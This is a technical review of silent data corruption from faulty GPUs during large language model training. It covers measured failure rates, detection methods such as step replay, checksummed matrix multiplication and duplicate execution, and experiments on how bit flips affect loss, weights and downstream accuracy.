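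The overall rate at ByteDance is within the range that the Gemini team estimated three years earlier for different chips. The rate fell by more than half during the deployment, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of faulty GPUs. Clusters that are new or have never been checked for such GPUs may therefore have higher rates. Visible failures alone were about three times as frequent in the Llama 3 run, but ByteDance had tested its GPUs strictly before training, and the two companies may have used different criteria for attributing a failure to silent corruption.

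Even the figure of 18 is a minimum, because AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications to save time and skipped some smaller operations entirely. Other methods found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

Other ByteDance figures are harder to turn into a rate. Zheng and colleagues found 40 defective GPUs with a different system but do not give the number of GPU-hours. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 faulty machines that had passed health checks before training. ByteDance has used these systems together, so the same hardware may appear in more than one count.

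Zheng and colleagues also cite 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months when they discuss how common silent corruption is. The number comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which lists 5,506 of these incidents as hung jobs, 442 as slowdowns and only 148 as NaN values. Some of the NaN values came from bad data or programming errors. In ByteDance's largest jobs, engineers traced four NaN incidents in one month, three to infrastructure and one to user code.

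### Screening idle machines

The simplest way to find a faulty chip is to take its machine out of service and give it calculations with known answers. This does not affect the running job if the machine is idle. Published detection rates vary widely. Wan and colleagues reported that Nvidia's diagnostic program had a detection rate of 70%. When Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's tests on eight machines that had produced silent errors in training, the tests detected only two.

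Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to selection. Their eight machines had passed strict tests before joining the cluster, so machines with easily detected faults had already been excluded. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to an operator who already screens new hardware and wants to know what screening misses.

A test can also miss a fault because it is too short or uses the wrong numbers. At Adept, a faulty machine usually produced an error within 1,000 seconds and almost never took longer than 10,000. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find a faulty machine, and at the rates that Zheng and colleagues measured, some GPUs could pass such tests for much longer. Adept's engineers may not have found faults that produce errors so rarely.

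Operators can make the test resemble training. In one ByteDance test, every machine loads the same small reference model, runs one training step on fixed input and compares its output bit for bit with that of the others. If this finds nothing, the engineers can replay the job on groups of machines. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23:

1. The engineers divide the machines into six groups of four consecutive numbers. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails.
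2. They regroup the machines by the remainder after dividing their numbers by six. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails.
3. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so they remove it.

This method takes two rounds of tests instead of 24 separate ones. It works if only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical, and if the fault appears in both rounds. A GPU that fails once in a million replays would probably pass both.

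### Replaying suspicious steps

Engineers can replay the exact computation that looked wrong instead of guessing which inputs trigger a fault. The replay must be deterministic, because otherwise differences in the order of addition would look like hardware errors.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how silent errors were detected in a run on several groups of 8,960 of Google's TPU chips. In earlier runs, engineers could take many hours to find a machine with silent errors, and then had to roll back and repeat many steps. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums (short summaries of intermediate results) from each chip. This usually identified a faulty chip within a few minutes.

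The software replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these replays revealed genuine hardware corruption. The share of all steps known to be corrupted is therefore

0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015 = 0.015%

or about one step in 6,700. A run of one million steps would have about 2,500 replays, of which 150 would confirm a fault. The other 94% were false alarms, but they added only about a quarter of a percent to the number of steps. By comparison, replays and rollbacks for debugging the model made up about 4.5% of the steps computed.

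The 0.015% leaves out every corrupted step on which the metrics looked normal. It may also leave out faults that produced the same wrong result in the replay, since the two checksums would match. The number of missed steps is unknown, but Zheng and colleagues found that monitoring the loss and the size of the gradient caught only 25% of defective GPUs. If Google's metrics caught the same share of corrupted steps, the true figure would be about 0.06%, though this is a rough estimate because Google may well use better metrics. The 0.015% also measures corrupted steps rather than defective chips, and one bad chip can corrupt many steps before the software excludes it.

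Altenbernd and Wiesner tested a similar method on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Their software looks for potentially harmful updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one.

ByteDance's SDCHunter, described by Zheng and colleagues, searches for the faulty GPU in two stages. After an alarm, it splits the cluster into halves that train on the same data from the same checkpoint. It compares hashes of the values passed between sections of the model, which usually takes fewer than 100 steps. Once it finds a suspect group of GPUs, the main job resumes without them. SDCHunter then replays the step on that group and on a healthy one, comparing every intermediate result until it finds the first difference and the GPU that produced it.

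The engineers could not use a smaller copy of the job instead because, in their tests, going from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did. Adding too many measurements was also a problem because it altered the timing of the computation, and two defective GPUs then made fewer errors.

| Method | Defective GPUs detected | Injected faults detected | Average delay | Added running time |
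|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | Not tested | Offline | Offline |
| Vendor's hardware tests | 30% | Not tested | Offline | Offline |
| Watching the loss or gradient size | 25% | 16% to 17% | 109 to 127 steps | None |
| Checking the optimizer state against limits | 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
| Comparing all intermediate results | 100% | 100% | None | More than 1,000% |

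The 100% for SDCHunter may overstate its detection rate. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 40 GPUs, the same number that SDCHunter itself had found in production. If the test used those GPUs, a perfect score was guaranteed. The 91% for artificial errors is a better guide, though artificial errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

Exact replay also requires the original run to be deterministic. Zheng and colleagues found that determinism changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, while *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cited a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed. The slowdown probably depends on how much the software must hold constant. ByteDance fixes the order of operations for one setup, which is easier than producing identical bits on every setup.

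### Checksummed matrix multiplication

Replay usually starts only after something has looked wrong. A checksum can test a calculation while the run continues. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and the row sums of a product can be calculated in two ways:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

Here 1 stands for a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the column (11, 15) gives the same sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip had returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 97, which doesn't match the 93 calculated from the row sums of B.

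The check adds little computation because it takes about n² multiplications, while multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³. However, rounding makes small hardware errors hard to detect. In bf16, it can change each result between 256 and 512 by up to 1. If a row has 2,000 results of this size and the rounding errors are random, their sum will typically be off by about 26, so a hardware error of 10 would be too small to distinguish from rounding. An alarm threshold low enough to catch it would constantly trigger false alarms.

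AEGIS avoids much of this noise by taking the checksum before the final rounding. This is possible because the GPU's matrix units add up their products in a 32-bit format and round to bf16 only at the end. In tests with artificial errors, this version detected nearly all errors as large as its own typical rounding noise. The version based on the rounded results did equally well only when errors were about 10,000 times as large, and it never located a real fault in production. The better version presumably misses errors in the final rounding, which happens after the checksum is taken. No checksum of this kind can detect a wrong value that was already in A or B.

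An even simpler check for attention compares the column sums of dO, the gradient of the output, with those of dV, the gradient of the attention values. The backward pass computes dV = PᵀdO, where P is the matrix of attention weights. Each row of P holds the weights that one token gives to other tokens, which always add up to 1, so the column sums of dV and dO must be equal. An error in any of several earlier calculations would also break this equality, so one comparison covers much of the attention layer.

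AEGIS treats a checksum mismatch only as a suspected fault. It saves the few rows or columns it needs, repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU waits for data from other machines, and reports a fault only if the bits of the two results differ. In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. Checking every multiplication instead of a sample would raise the average slowdown to 1.6–2.4%, depending on the type of checksum.

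### Duplicate execution

The most direct check is to perform every calculation twice and compare the results. It needs no threshold, because healthy hardware must give the same bits both times, but it doubles the work. If the results differ, deciding automatically which is right takes a third calculation.

Training already repeats some calculations, however, because GPUs often discard intermediate results from the forward pass to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) uses this repetition as a check and does the remaining duplicate calculations while GPUs would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 GPUs, this reduced training speed by 3% to 14%. Nobody has published a test of duplicating every calculation on thousands of GPUs.

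AEGIS also compares fingerprints of the original and recomputed results, but without repeating the rest of the computation. This recomputation check found 12 of its 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. The check covers more types of operation than the checksums, which AEGIS ran on only a sample. The check's usefulness depends on how much a run recomputes. Elsen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that recomputation was falling out of favour because it slows training, but Park and colleagues call it standard practice in large runs.

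Comparing two results from the same chip does not reveal a defect that produces the same wrong number both times. Lei and colleagues found only intermittent faults, but they would have had trouble finding any other kind with their method. One of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested got every 64-bit matrix multiplication wrong, and repeating a calculation on that GPU might not have revealed the fault. Repeating the calculation on a different machine would solve this problem but would require moving more data between machines.

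Xia and colleagues reduce the extra computation by duplicating only the calculation of the query and key vectors in attention, where an error is hard to detect afterwards. For other parts of the forward pass, their software compares the size of the values on different machines. These checks added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time of two small models. Xia and colleagues assume that an error will not repeat, which fits errors caused by cosmic rays better than those caused by worn-out circuits.

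A form of duplication that takes less compute uses copies that a run already keeps. If every machine stores the full weights and optimizer state, the machines can regularly compare checksums of them, and a machine whose checksum differs has probably made an error. Adept's engineers once found that a third of their machines had one checksum and the other two thirds had another, and they couldn't tell which was right. That many machines could not have made the same error independently. The error had spread when the machines shared gradients. They do this in a ring, first adding up the gradients piece by piece and then passing the totals round. If a total changes on its way from one machine to the next, every machine further along receives the wrong value.

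This check cannot detect an error that a machine makes before the gradients are combined, because all the machines then receive the same wrong total. It also cannot detect errors in updates when the software divides the weights and optimizer state among the machines instead of copying them to each one.

### Faults that look like software bugs

Zheng and colleagues write that engineers tend to suspect software first and consider hardware only after ruling out everything else, which can take days or weeks. This is reasonable because bugs are far more common than faulty chips, but the two can produce identical symptoms.

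The investigation at Adept began with a sudden NaN. The engineers resumed from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, and the NaN returned at a different step. They then made training deterministic. The numbers matched exactly across runs until the first NaN, which still appeared at a different step each time. One run produced no NaN, but its loss differed slightly from that of all the earlier runs, a difference nobody would have noticed without those runs for comparison.

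To find the cause, the engineers ran the deterministic job separately on every machine. Within 1,000 seconds, one machine produced a different result. They replaced the machine, and training continued for weeks without a NaN.

An error that appears at a different step in each run does not prove a hardware fault. Zhou and colleagues describe a model for images and text, trained on about a thousand GPUs, whose gradients began to look abnormal after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days rerunning the job, changing settings and replacing parts of the code, but made no progress. The problem appeared at different steps and in different layers each time.

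The cause was a software bug in the backward pass of the embedding layer. With rare combinations of tokens, two parts of the program could write to the same memory location at once, and the result depended on which finished first. This changed a few numbers on one GPU, and the wrong values spread to other GPUs. The loss was off by 0.00001 at the first step with a difference. The engineers had been searching the forward pass, where the symptoms appeared, but the error came from the backward pass of the previous step.

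Zhou and colleagues' system, OpGuard, compares fingerprints of intermediate results from a suspect run and a reference run, and reports the first place where they differ. In about 15 minutes, it led engineers to faulty code that had been in PyTorch for seven years.

In another case, the hardware was at fault. A GPU got one bit wrong while sorting tokens among the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, so one token went to the wrong group. About 30 operations later, the program crashed because two tables had different sizes. The error message pointed to code that was correct, and engineers took 14 days to find the cause. With OpGuard, the diagnosis took about half an hour, mostly for tests to confirm that the GPU was faulty.

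The most reliable way to distinguish a hardware fault from a software bug is to check whether the error stays with one machine or occurs wherever the same code runs. A faulty GPU should eventually fail on a calculation that other GPUs get right, whereas a bug can appear on any of them. Even a bitwise mismatch on one machine is not enough to establish a hardware fault. AEGIS once raised an alarm that was caused by a bug in the training software, which had written data to the wrong place in memory.

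Repeated runs from the same checkpoint can also help show whether hardware caused a spike. ByteDance engineers once started ten runs from one checkpoint. The first two had similar loss spikes, the next two had none, and four of the later runs spiked at different steps. The engineers eventually found a defective GPU. K2-Horizon's attempts from step 199,500 also had mixed results, but the spikes all came within a few steps of each other. That points more to the model's state and the text it was training on than to a faulty chip, though only an exact replay on other machines could rule out a faulty chip.

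## What silent faults do to a model in training

An undetected faulty GPU keeps producing wrong numbers during the run, but most of them do no visible harm. The size of each error depends on which of the number's bits the hardware got wrong.

### One flipped bit

In bf16 (bfloat16 in full), a number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. If the exponent bits encode the whole number E and the fraction bits encode F, the size of the number is

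2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

except at the ends of the range, where an E of 255 stands for infinity or NaN and an E of 0 for zero and the tiniest numbers. For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and F is 0.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.125 |
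| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

According to Xia and colleagues, flipping the lowest exponent bit changes a number by a factor of 2, the next by 4, then 16, 256 and so on, each factor being the square of the one before. The number grows if the bit was 0 and shrinks if it was 1. Shrinking usually does little harm because the value just drops out of a sum, but a value that has grown by a factor of 65,536 can outweigh everything added to it.

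A bit flip is more likely to enlarge a small gradient, because more of its exponent bits are 0. A gradient of 2⁻¹⁷ (about 0.0000076) has an E of 110 (01101110), and flipping the fifth exponent bit from the right turns it into 0.5. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same factor before the update. The gradient in this example becomes 0.25 during the backward pass, so its fifth exponent bit is 1 and flipping it makes the gradient smaller. The top exponent bit is still 0, so flipping that bit would make the gradient larger.

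### From one GPU to every copy of the model

Suppose the flip from 0.0000076 to 0.5 happens on one of 1,000 machines, each with a full copy of the model, and the other 999 compute 0.0000076. The machines average their gradients before the update. This divides the error by 1,000, but the average is still about 67 times as large as it should be. Every machine then applies this average to its own copy.

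An error in the forward pass can affect more weights. A wrong output from one layer feeds into the later layers on the same machine and changes the model's predictions for that passage. The backward pass starts from those predictions, so the machine may return wrong gradients for many weights.

Gradient clipping limits the damage only partly. It scales down the whole gradient by the same factor, so if one wrong entry makes the gradient 100 times too long, the correct entries shrink to a hundredth of their size and the wrong one still dominates. Adam limits how far a single weight can move, because it divides by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients, and a huge gradient also increases v. If β₁ is 0.9, Adam's formulas give the following results for one gradient that is far too large.

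| Effect on the weight | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in that step | 3.2 learning rates | 0.45 learning rates |
| Total movement from the error | 32 learning rates | 6 learning rates |
| Steps until v is near normal, if the gradient was 1,000 times too large | 6,900 | 210 |

A weight normally moves by no more than about one learning rate per step. Until v, the running average of squared gradients, has recovered, the weight hardly responds to correct gradients.

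The most extreme errors can cancel a whole batch's contribution to an update. Clipping squares every gradient entry, and the square of 1.7 × 10³⁸ is too large even for a 32-bit number. The gradient's calculated length becomes infinite, so clipping multiplies all entries by the clipping limit divided by infinity, which is zero. When Altenbernd and Wiesner injected such errors, the weights moved only by momentum from earlier steps. In a large cluster, one GPU could cancel the work of thousands of others this way, although their experiments used only one. Without clipping, v became infinite, Adam divided by infinity, and training stalled permanently.

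### Training on defective machines

Experiments on real defective hardware are rare, because operators repair or remove such machines when they find them. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests. Some had passed at first and began to fail after use in training. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every operation. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from faulty hardware.

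The researchers first compared the defective machine's output with the correct output at each attention and feed-forward sub-layer, then overwrote its values with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Three machines made no errors in this test. On Node 11, the worst, an average of 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong, while on Node 14 fewer than one in ten billion were. The errors came in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of more than 100.

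The effect on the gradient was much smaller. In a model with eight billion weights, the researchers reset both machines to the same weights after every step and compared their gradients. The norm of the largest error on any machine was 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm. On the median machine, the largest error was 0.8%.

They then let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps of about a million tokens each. The loss curves were nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights drifted apart. On Node 13, the weights matched exactly until step 450 and then separated quickly.

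The weights drifted at a similar rate on most machines, although some machines made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues therefore think that the hardware only triggers the drift. The loss surface is sharp, so a small change in the weights can noticeably change later gradients. An error changes the weights slightly, and ordinary training then widens the difference. If this explanation is right, a single early error can lead to about as much drift as constant errors, and the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how serious the fault was.

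Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing model with seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned it again on healthy hardware with a different seed, which changed the data order. The table leaves out two failed runs on Node 6.

| Task | Accuracy, healthy machine | Accuracy, defective machines | Answers changed by another seed | Most answers changed by a defective machine |
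|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.7% to 90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 34.5% to 38.6% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 84.2% to 88.3% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 83.4% to 87.1% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 89.9% to 90.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 87.1% to 88.1% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that faulty hardware changed the model's answers no more than a different random seed did. This holds for five of the six tasks. On ScienceQA, six faulty machines changed more answers than the other seed did, but none of them lowered accuracy. The comparison is rough because each task had only one alternative seed.

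The models fine-tuned on Node 6 scored zero on CosmosQA and RACE but were normal on the other four tasks. Guessing among four choices would get about a quarter right, so the two failed models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. On CosmosQA, Node 6's loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning. Nodes 4 and 7 also had spikes on that task, but in the middle of fine-tuning, and their models recovered to score 90.3%. The timing of the spike may therefore have mattered more than the fault itself.

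Each model trained entirely on one defective machine. In a large cluster, such a machine would contribute only a small share of every gradient, so its errors would be less visible than they were in the experiment. However, the pre-training runs were too short to rule out later damage. They covered 2,500 steps of a schedule that would have taken 100,000, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 2,000. The measurements also suppressed some of the faults, because comparing sub-layers slowed the machines down. Node 14 hardly ever failed in that test, but it gave a wrong gradient at every step when the researchers checked less often.

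### Faults in an unstable run

None of these pre-training runs had a loss spike. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (2025), three of the same researchers, Pei, Lausen and Karypis, then looked for conditions that would produce one. They pre-trained a smaller model on 12 defective machines for 5,000 steps and varied the learning rate and β₂. They also started some runs from a checkpoint made on healthy hardware and continued those to step 6,000.

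| Start | Learning rate | β₂ | Loss, healthy machine | Worst result, defective machines | Machines more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | +0.17% | 0 |
| New weights | 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | +0.32% | 0 |
| New weights | 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | Diverged | 5 |
| New weights | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | +0.27% | 0 |
| New weights | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | +3.08% | 6 |
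| Step 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.607 | +0.05% | 0 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 2.685 | +1.21% | 5 |

Silent faults did the most harm in unstable runs and barely mattered in stable ones. They also did more harm when β₂ was higher. This fits the calculation for a single wrong gradient, which moves a weight about five times as far when β₂ is 0.999 as when it is 0.95. But the higher value also caused more spikes on healthy hardware, so the experiment can't show whether the extra harm came from these larger weight changes or from less stable training.

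The highest learning rate gave the lowest loss on healthy hardware, so a team that tunes the learning rate on healthy machines could choose the one at which faults are most dangerous. At that learning rate, the runs from step 2,000 went well even on defective machines. Pei and colleagues therefore conclude that a run is most vulnerable during the warm-up, which lasted 1,750 steps. The runs in the last row of the table are an exception. They began well after the warm-up and were stable on healthy hardware, but several had severe spikes on defective machines.

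Larger models can also trigger faults that smaller ones don't. One machine made no errors with the standard model, whose internal vectors have 2,304 entries. With vectors of 6,144 entries, its gradients began to spike, the loss rose slowly, and then NaNs appeared. Skipping the steps with NaNs did not stop the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps. By the time a NaN appears, finite errors may already have damaged the weights. Pei and colleagues suspect that the wider model puts more load on the chips and produces more extreme numbers, which an error can more easily turn into NaN.

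### How often the fault strikes

Researchers can't control when a defective machine fails, so they use fault injection to study how the error rate affects training. Altenbernd and Wiesner intercepted matrix-multiplication instructions on a GPU, flipped a bit in one of the inputs and restored it afterwards, so that only the result was wrong. In a model with 60 million weights, flips in fraction bits and the sign bit had no measurable effect on the loss, but flips in some exponent bits did. For one exponent bit in one operation of the backward pass, the loss after 1,000 steps depended strongly on how often the bit was flipped.

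| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, Altenbernd and Wiesner injected faults into the two most sensitive operations, once every 100 steps on average, with each fault lasting one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the model with 60 million weights, from 3.25 to 3.37 with 350 million, and from 3.26 to 3.34 with 1.3 billion. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. When the software recomputed suspicious steps, the final loss was the same as without faults at all three sizes. But Altenbernd and Wiesner switched off the injection during the recomputation, when a real fault could recur.

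Altenbernd and Wiesner describe these rates as a stress test. Google confirmed corruption in about one step in 6,700 while training Gemini 2.5. If Google had not repeated those steps and each had set training back by 40 steps, a run of a million steps would have lost about 6,000 steps of progress, or 0.6%. This estimate is probably too high for the faults Google found, because Altenbernd and Wiesner chose especially harmful faults and had no other GPUs to dilute their effect. It also leaves out the faults Google missed.

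*LLM-PRISM* studied permanent defects. The researchers simulated the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU with single wires stuck at 0 or 1 and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then completed 7,664 training runs of GPT-2, an older language model, with either 124 million or 355 million weights. In each run, they reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs. To cover defects that cause errors only intermittently, they varied the share of training steps with an error from 0.1% to 100%.

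Errors in up to 1% of steps left the model's perplexity indistinguishable from that of a fault-free run. Damage appeared once errors reached 5% of steps, and it was worse when the fault began earlier, which agrees with Pei and colleagues' finding that training is more vulnerable during warm-up. Even when every step had errors, the outcome depended mostly on the particular defect. In the 16-bit format FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the 95th percentile was 192.

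The number format affected how runs failed. These are the results for the smaller model, where "unchanged" means a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value.

| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

*LLM-PRISM* calls FP8 the most resilient format because nearly all the FP8 runs that survived were unchanged, although FP8 runs also crashed most often. FP8 still has an advantage for someone worried about hidden damage, because a crash is visible. The paper attributes the extra crashes to narrower ranges of representable numbers, but this doesn't fit bf16, which has a far wider range than FP16. A better explanation for bf16 may be that flipping its top exponent bit can change a number by a factor of 2¹²⁸, compared with 2¹⁶ in FP16, so a flip more often leads to infinity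 or NaN.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

The studies disagree about whether the forward pass is robust to errors. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that it is. Errors there sometimes caused small loss spikes, but only errors in the backward pass produced gradient norms as high as 10¹⁹, compared with a normal value of about 2. In *LLM-PRISM*, errors in the forward pass were among the most harmful, along with errors in the gradients that each layer passes back to the previous layer. The amount of corruption may explain the difference. Altenbernd and Wiesner confined each fault to one small part of the GPU, while the error patterns in *LLM-PRISM* can cover a whole row or block of results.

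Errors in the weight gradients did little harm in *LLM-PRISM*. The paper attributes this to momentum and to averaging across GPUs, which divides such an error by the number of GPUs. This can't be the whole reason, because averaging also divides the wrong gradients caused by a forward error. It probably matters more that a wrong weight gradient affects only one set of weights, while the other errors spread through several layers first.

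Xia and colleagues compared how faults in different components of a layer affect training. They trained two models, with 124 million and 135 million weights, for about 950 and 800 steps from a checkpoint. In 1% of the steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in the output of one component on one machine. For each component, they recorded the largest rise in the loss at any step and the difference remaining at the end, and compared both with the differences between fault-free runs.

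Errors in the attention values, the feed-forward network and the output of the whole layer caused the largest jumps in the loss, but correct updates soon reduced them. Errors in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but left the largest differences at the end. Errors in the normalization outputs caused both a large jump and a lasting difference.

Query and key errors are hard to detect because attention weights always add up to 1, so even a very wrong query produces an output of ordinary size. But that output draws on the wrong tokens, and the model learns from it. A wrong attention value is easier to notice because it passes through at full size. In the backward pass, the location of the error mattered much less than the size of the gradients.

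"Lasting" here means only until the end of a short run. The eight to ten faulty steps came at random points, so the last one may have been shortly before the final measurement. The same pattern also appeared with fewer faulty steps, in a different layer and with a different number of wrong values.

In a larger test, a model with the design of Llama 3.2-1B received 813 injections of ten wrong values each. Compared with the fault-free run, its final loss was 0.017 higher and its weights differed by only 0.69%, but its most likely next token changed at 5.8% of positions. With Xia and colleagues' protections, it changed at 0.9%. The model had been trained on only about 100 million tokens and still predicted text poorly, so its most likely token may have been unusually easy to change.

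### How realistic the injected faults are

The chip simulation in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* suggests that these experiments differ from real faults in ways that partly offset each other. Most bit-flip errors in the simulation affected several bits, but Altenbernd and Wiesner flipped one bit at a time. *LLM-PRISM* also gives single flips more weight than multiple ones, even though many of the same researchers wrote *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*.

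The simulated faults changed exponent bits least often, because the circuits for exponents are simpler than those for fractions. Altenbernd and Wiesner's harmful flips therefore represent a dangerous minority of errors, as do the errors produced by Xia and colleagues' method. If Xia and colleagues chose four of a number's 16 bits with equal probability, about 96% of the wrong values had at least one flipped exponent bit. The most common wrong value in the simulation was zero, which removes a contribution to a sum instead of overwhelming the others. A typical wrong value from a real chip is probably milder, then, than a typical injected one.

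A real fault can also corrupt many more values at once. Faults in the circuits that schedule a GPU's work often corrupted 20% to 75% of one processor's output. The wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, whereas in Xia and colleagues' experiments they appeared at random positions. Nobody has shown whether this regularity makes errors more or less harmful to training.

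Altenbernd and Wiesner injected errors only into matrix multiplications, which may miss the most common sources of error. Zheng and colleagues found that the GPU's units for complex mathematical functions fail more often than its matrix units. When Ma and colleagues added checksums to matrix multiplications, the checksums raised frequent alarms on only one of their defective machines. The faults on the other machines may have been elsewhere, but the checksums could also have missed small errors or slowed the machines enough to prevent errors.

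The simulation was limited to short test programs on a reduced GPU with two processors, and it modeled only wires permanently stuck at one value, not circuits that are sometimes too slow. Its developers argue that most defects would produce similar patterns because errors travel along the same circuits, but they did not test this. The injection studies are therefore most useful for explaining why some errors matter more than others. The experiments on defective machines are better evidence of how much harm real faults do, and they showed little harm in stable runs.

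### What the loss curve hides

A large, isolated error in the forward pass usually fades, while a burst of wrong gradients sets training back somewhat. Both are visible in the loss, though an engineer may mistake them for ordinary spikes. Repeated NaNs are also visible. In *LLM-PRISM*, occasional NaNs led to spikes, but the run recovered because the software skipped the affected updates. When NaNs were frequent, the software skipped so many updates that the loss rose and stayed high.

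Other runs in *LLM-PRISM* had no NaNs, but their loss settled smoothly above that of a fault-free run. Engineers could recognize this only by comparison with a fault-free run, which they don't have for a large model. In others, the loss matched the fault-free run's while the weights moved steadily away from that run's weights, so comparing loss curves would not have revealed the fault. The same happened on real hardware in Ma and colleagues' tests. Node 10 repeatedly gave wrong results, but its loss never differed visibly from the healthy machine's in pre-training or fine-tuning.

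It is less clear whether this hidden drift makes a model worse. *LLM-PRISM* tested versions of the larger GPT-2 model on two tasks, choosing missing words in children's books and working out what a pronoun refers to. Models with near-normal perplexity scored lower than fault-free ones on both, but the pronoun test has fewer than 300 questions, so small drops there are weak evidence. Ma and colleagues also found no general loss of accuracy after fine-tuning on defective machines.

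Hidden errors also make rollbacks less reliable. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly changes the loss only once in about 10,000 steps, ten or more checkpoints may already contain its errors by the time engineers notice. Resuming from the latest checkpoint would then restore the corrupted weights, even if engineers have removed the faulty GPU.

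## Whether these events change what the model learns

Corrupted weights do not necessarily make a model worse. An event can change a model's weights, its average scores or its behaviour in particular cases. Nearly every restart, spike or silent fault changes the weights, because even a rounding difference does. But changed weights alone are weak evidence that the model behaves differently. For example, swapping two neurons in a network, together with all their connections, changes many weights but no outputs.

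Average scores can also stay the same while individual answers change. If two models each get 80 of 100 questions right but fail on completely different questions, they differ on 40 of them. Two models can also refuse the same number of harmful requests but not the same requests, and a safety test that reports only the average would not show the difference.

### How far a small disturbance spreads

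The usual method for measuring this comes from research on small image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and colleagues trained a network up to a certain step, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. They then mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. If the mixtures have higher error than the two networks, a barrier separates the networks, and training has led them to different solutions. If there is no barrier, the networks are "linearly mode connected". According to *Model Merging* (2026), a review of this research, copies of standard image models end up connected if they are made after a point early in training.

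A different data order is a much larger disturbance than a single hardware fault. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, therefore gave both copies the same data in the same order, made the computation deterministic, and changed the weights of one copy only once. They measured the barrier as the largest value, for any α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αℓ(θ₁) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ₂)

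where θ₁ and θ₂ are the final weights of the two copies and ℓ is the training loss. For example, if both copies have a loss of 0.1 and an even mixture of their weights has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, it took a disturbance about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier. Reordering the copies' neurons to match did not remove the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

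This fits the fault experiments in which errors did the most harm early in training. Kwok and colleagues also found that a longer warm-up and larger batches made training less sensitive, while Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. The 0.5% figure comes from a small network that saw the same images many times, so it may not apply to language models.

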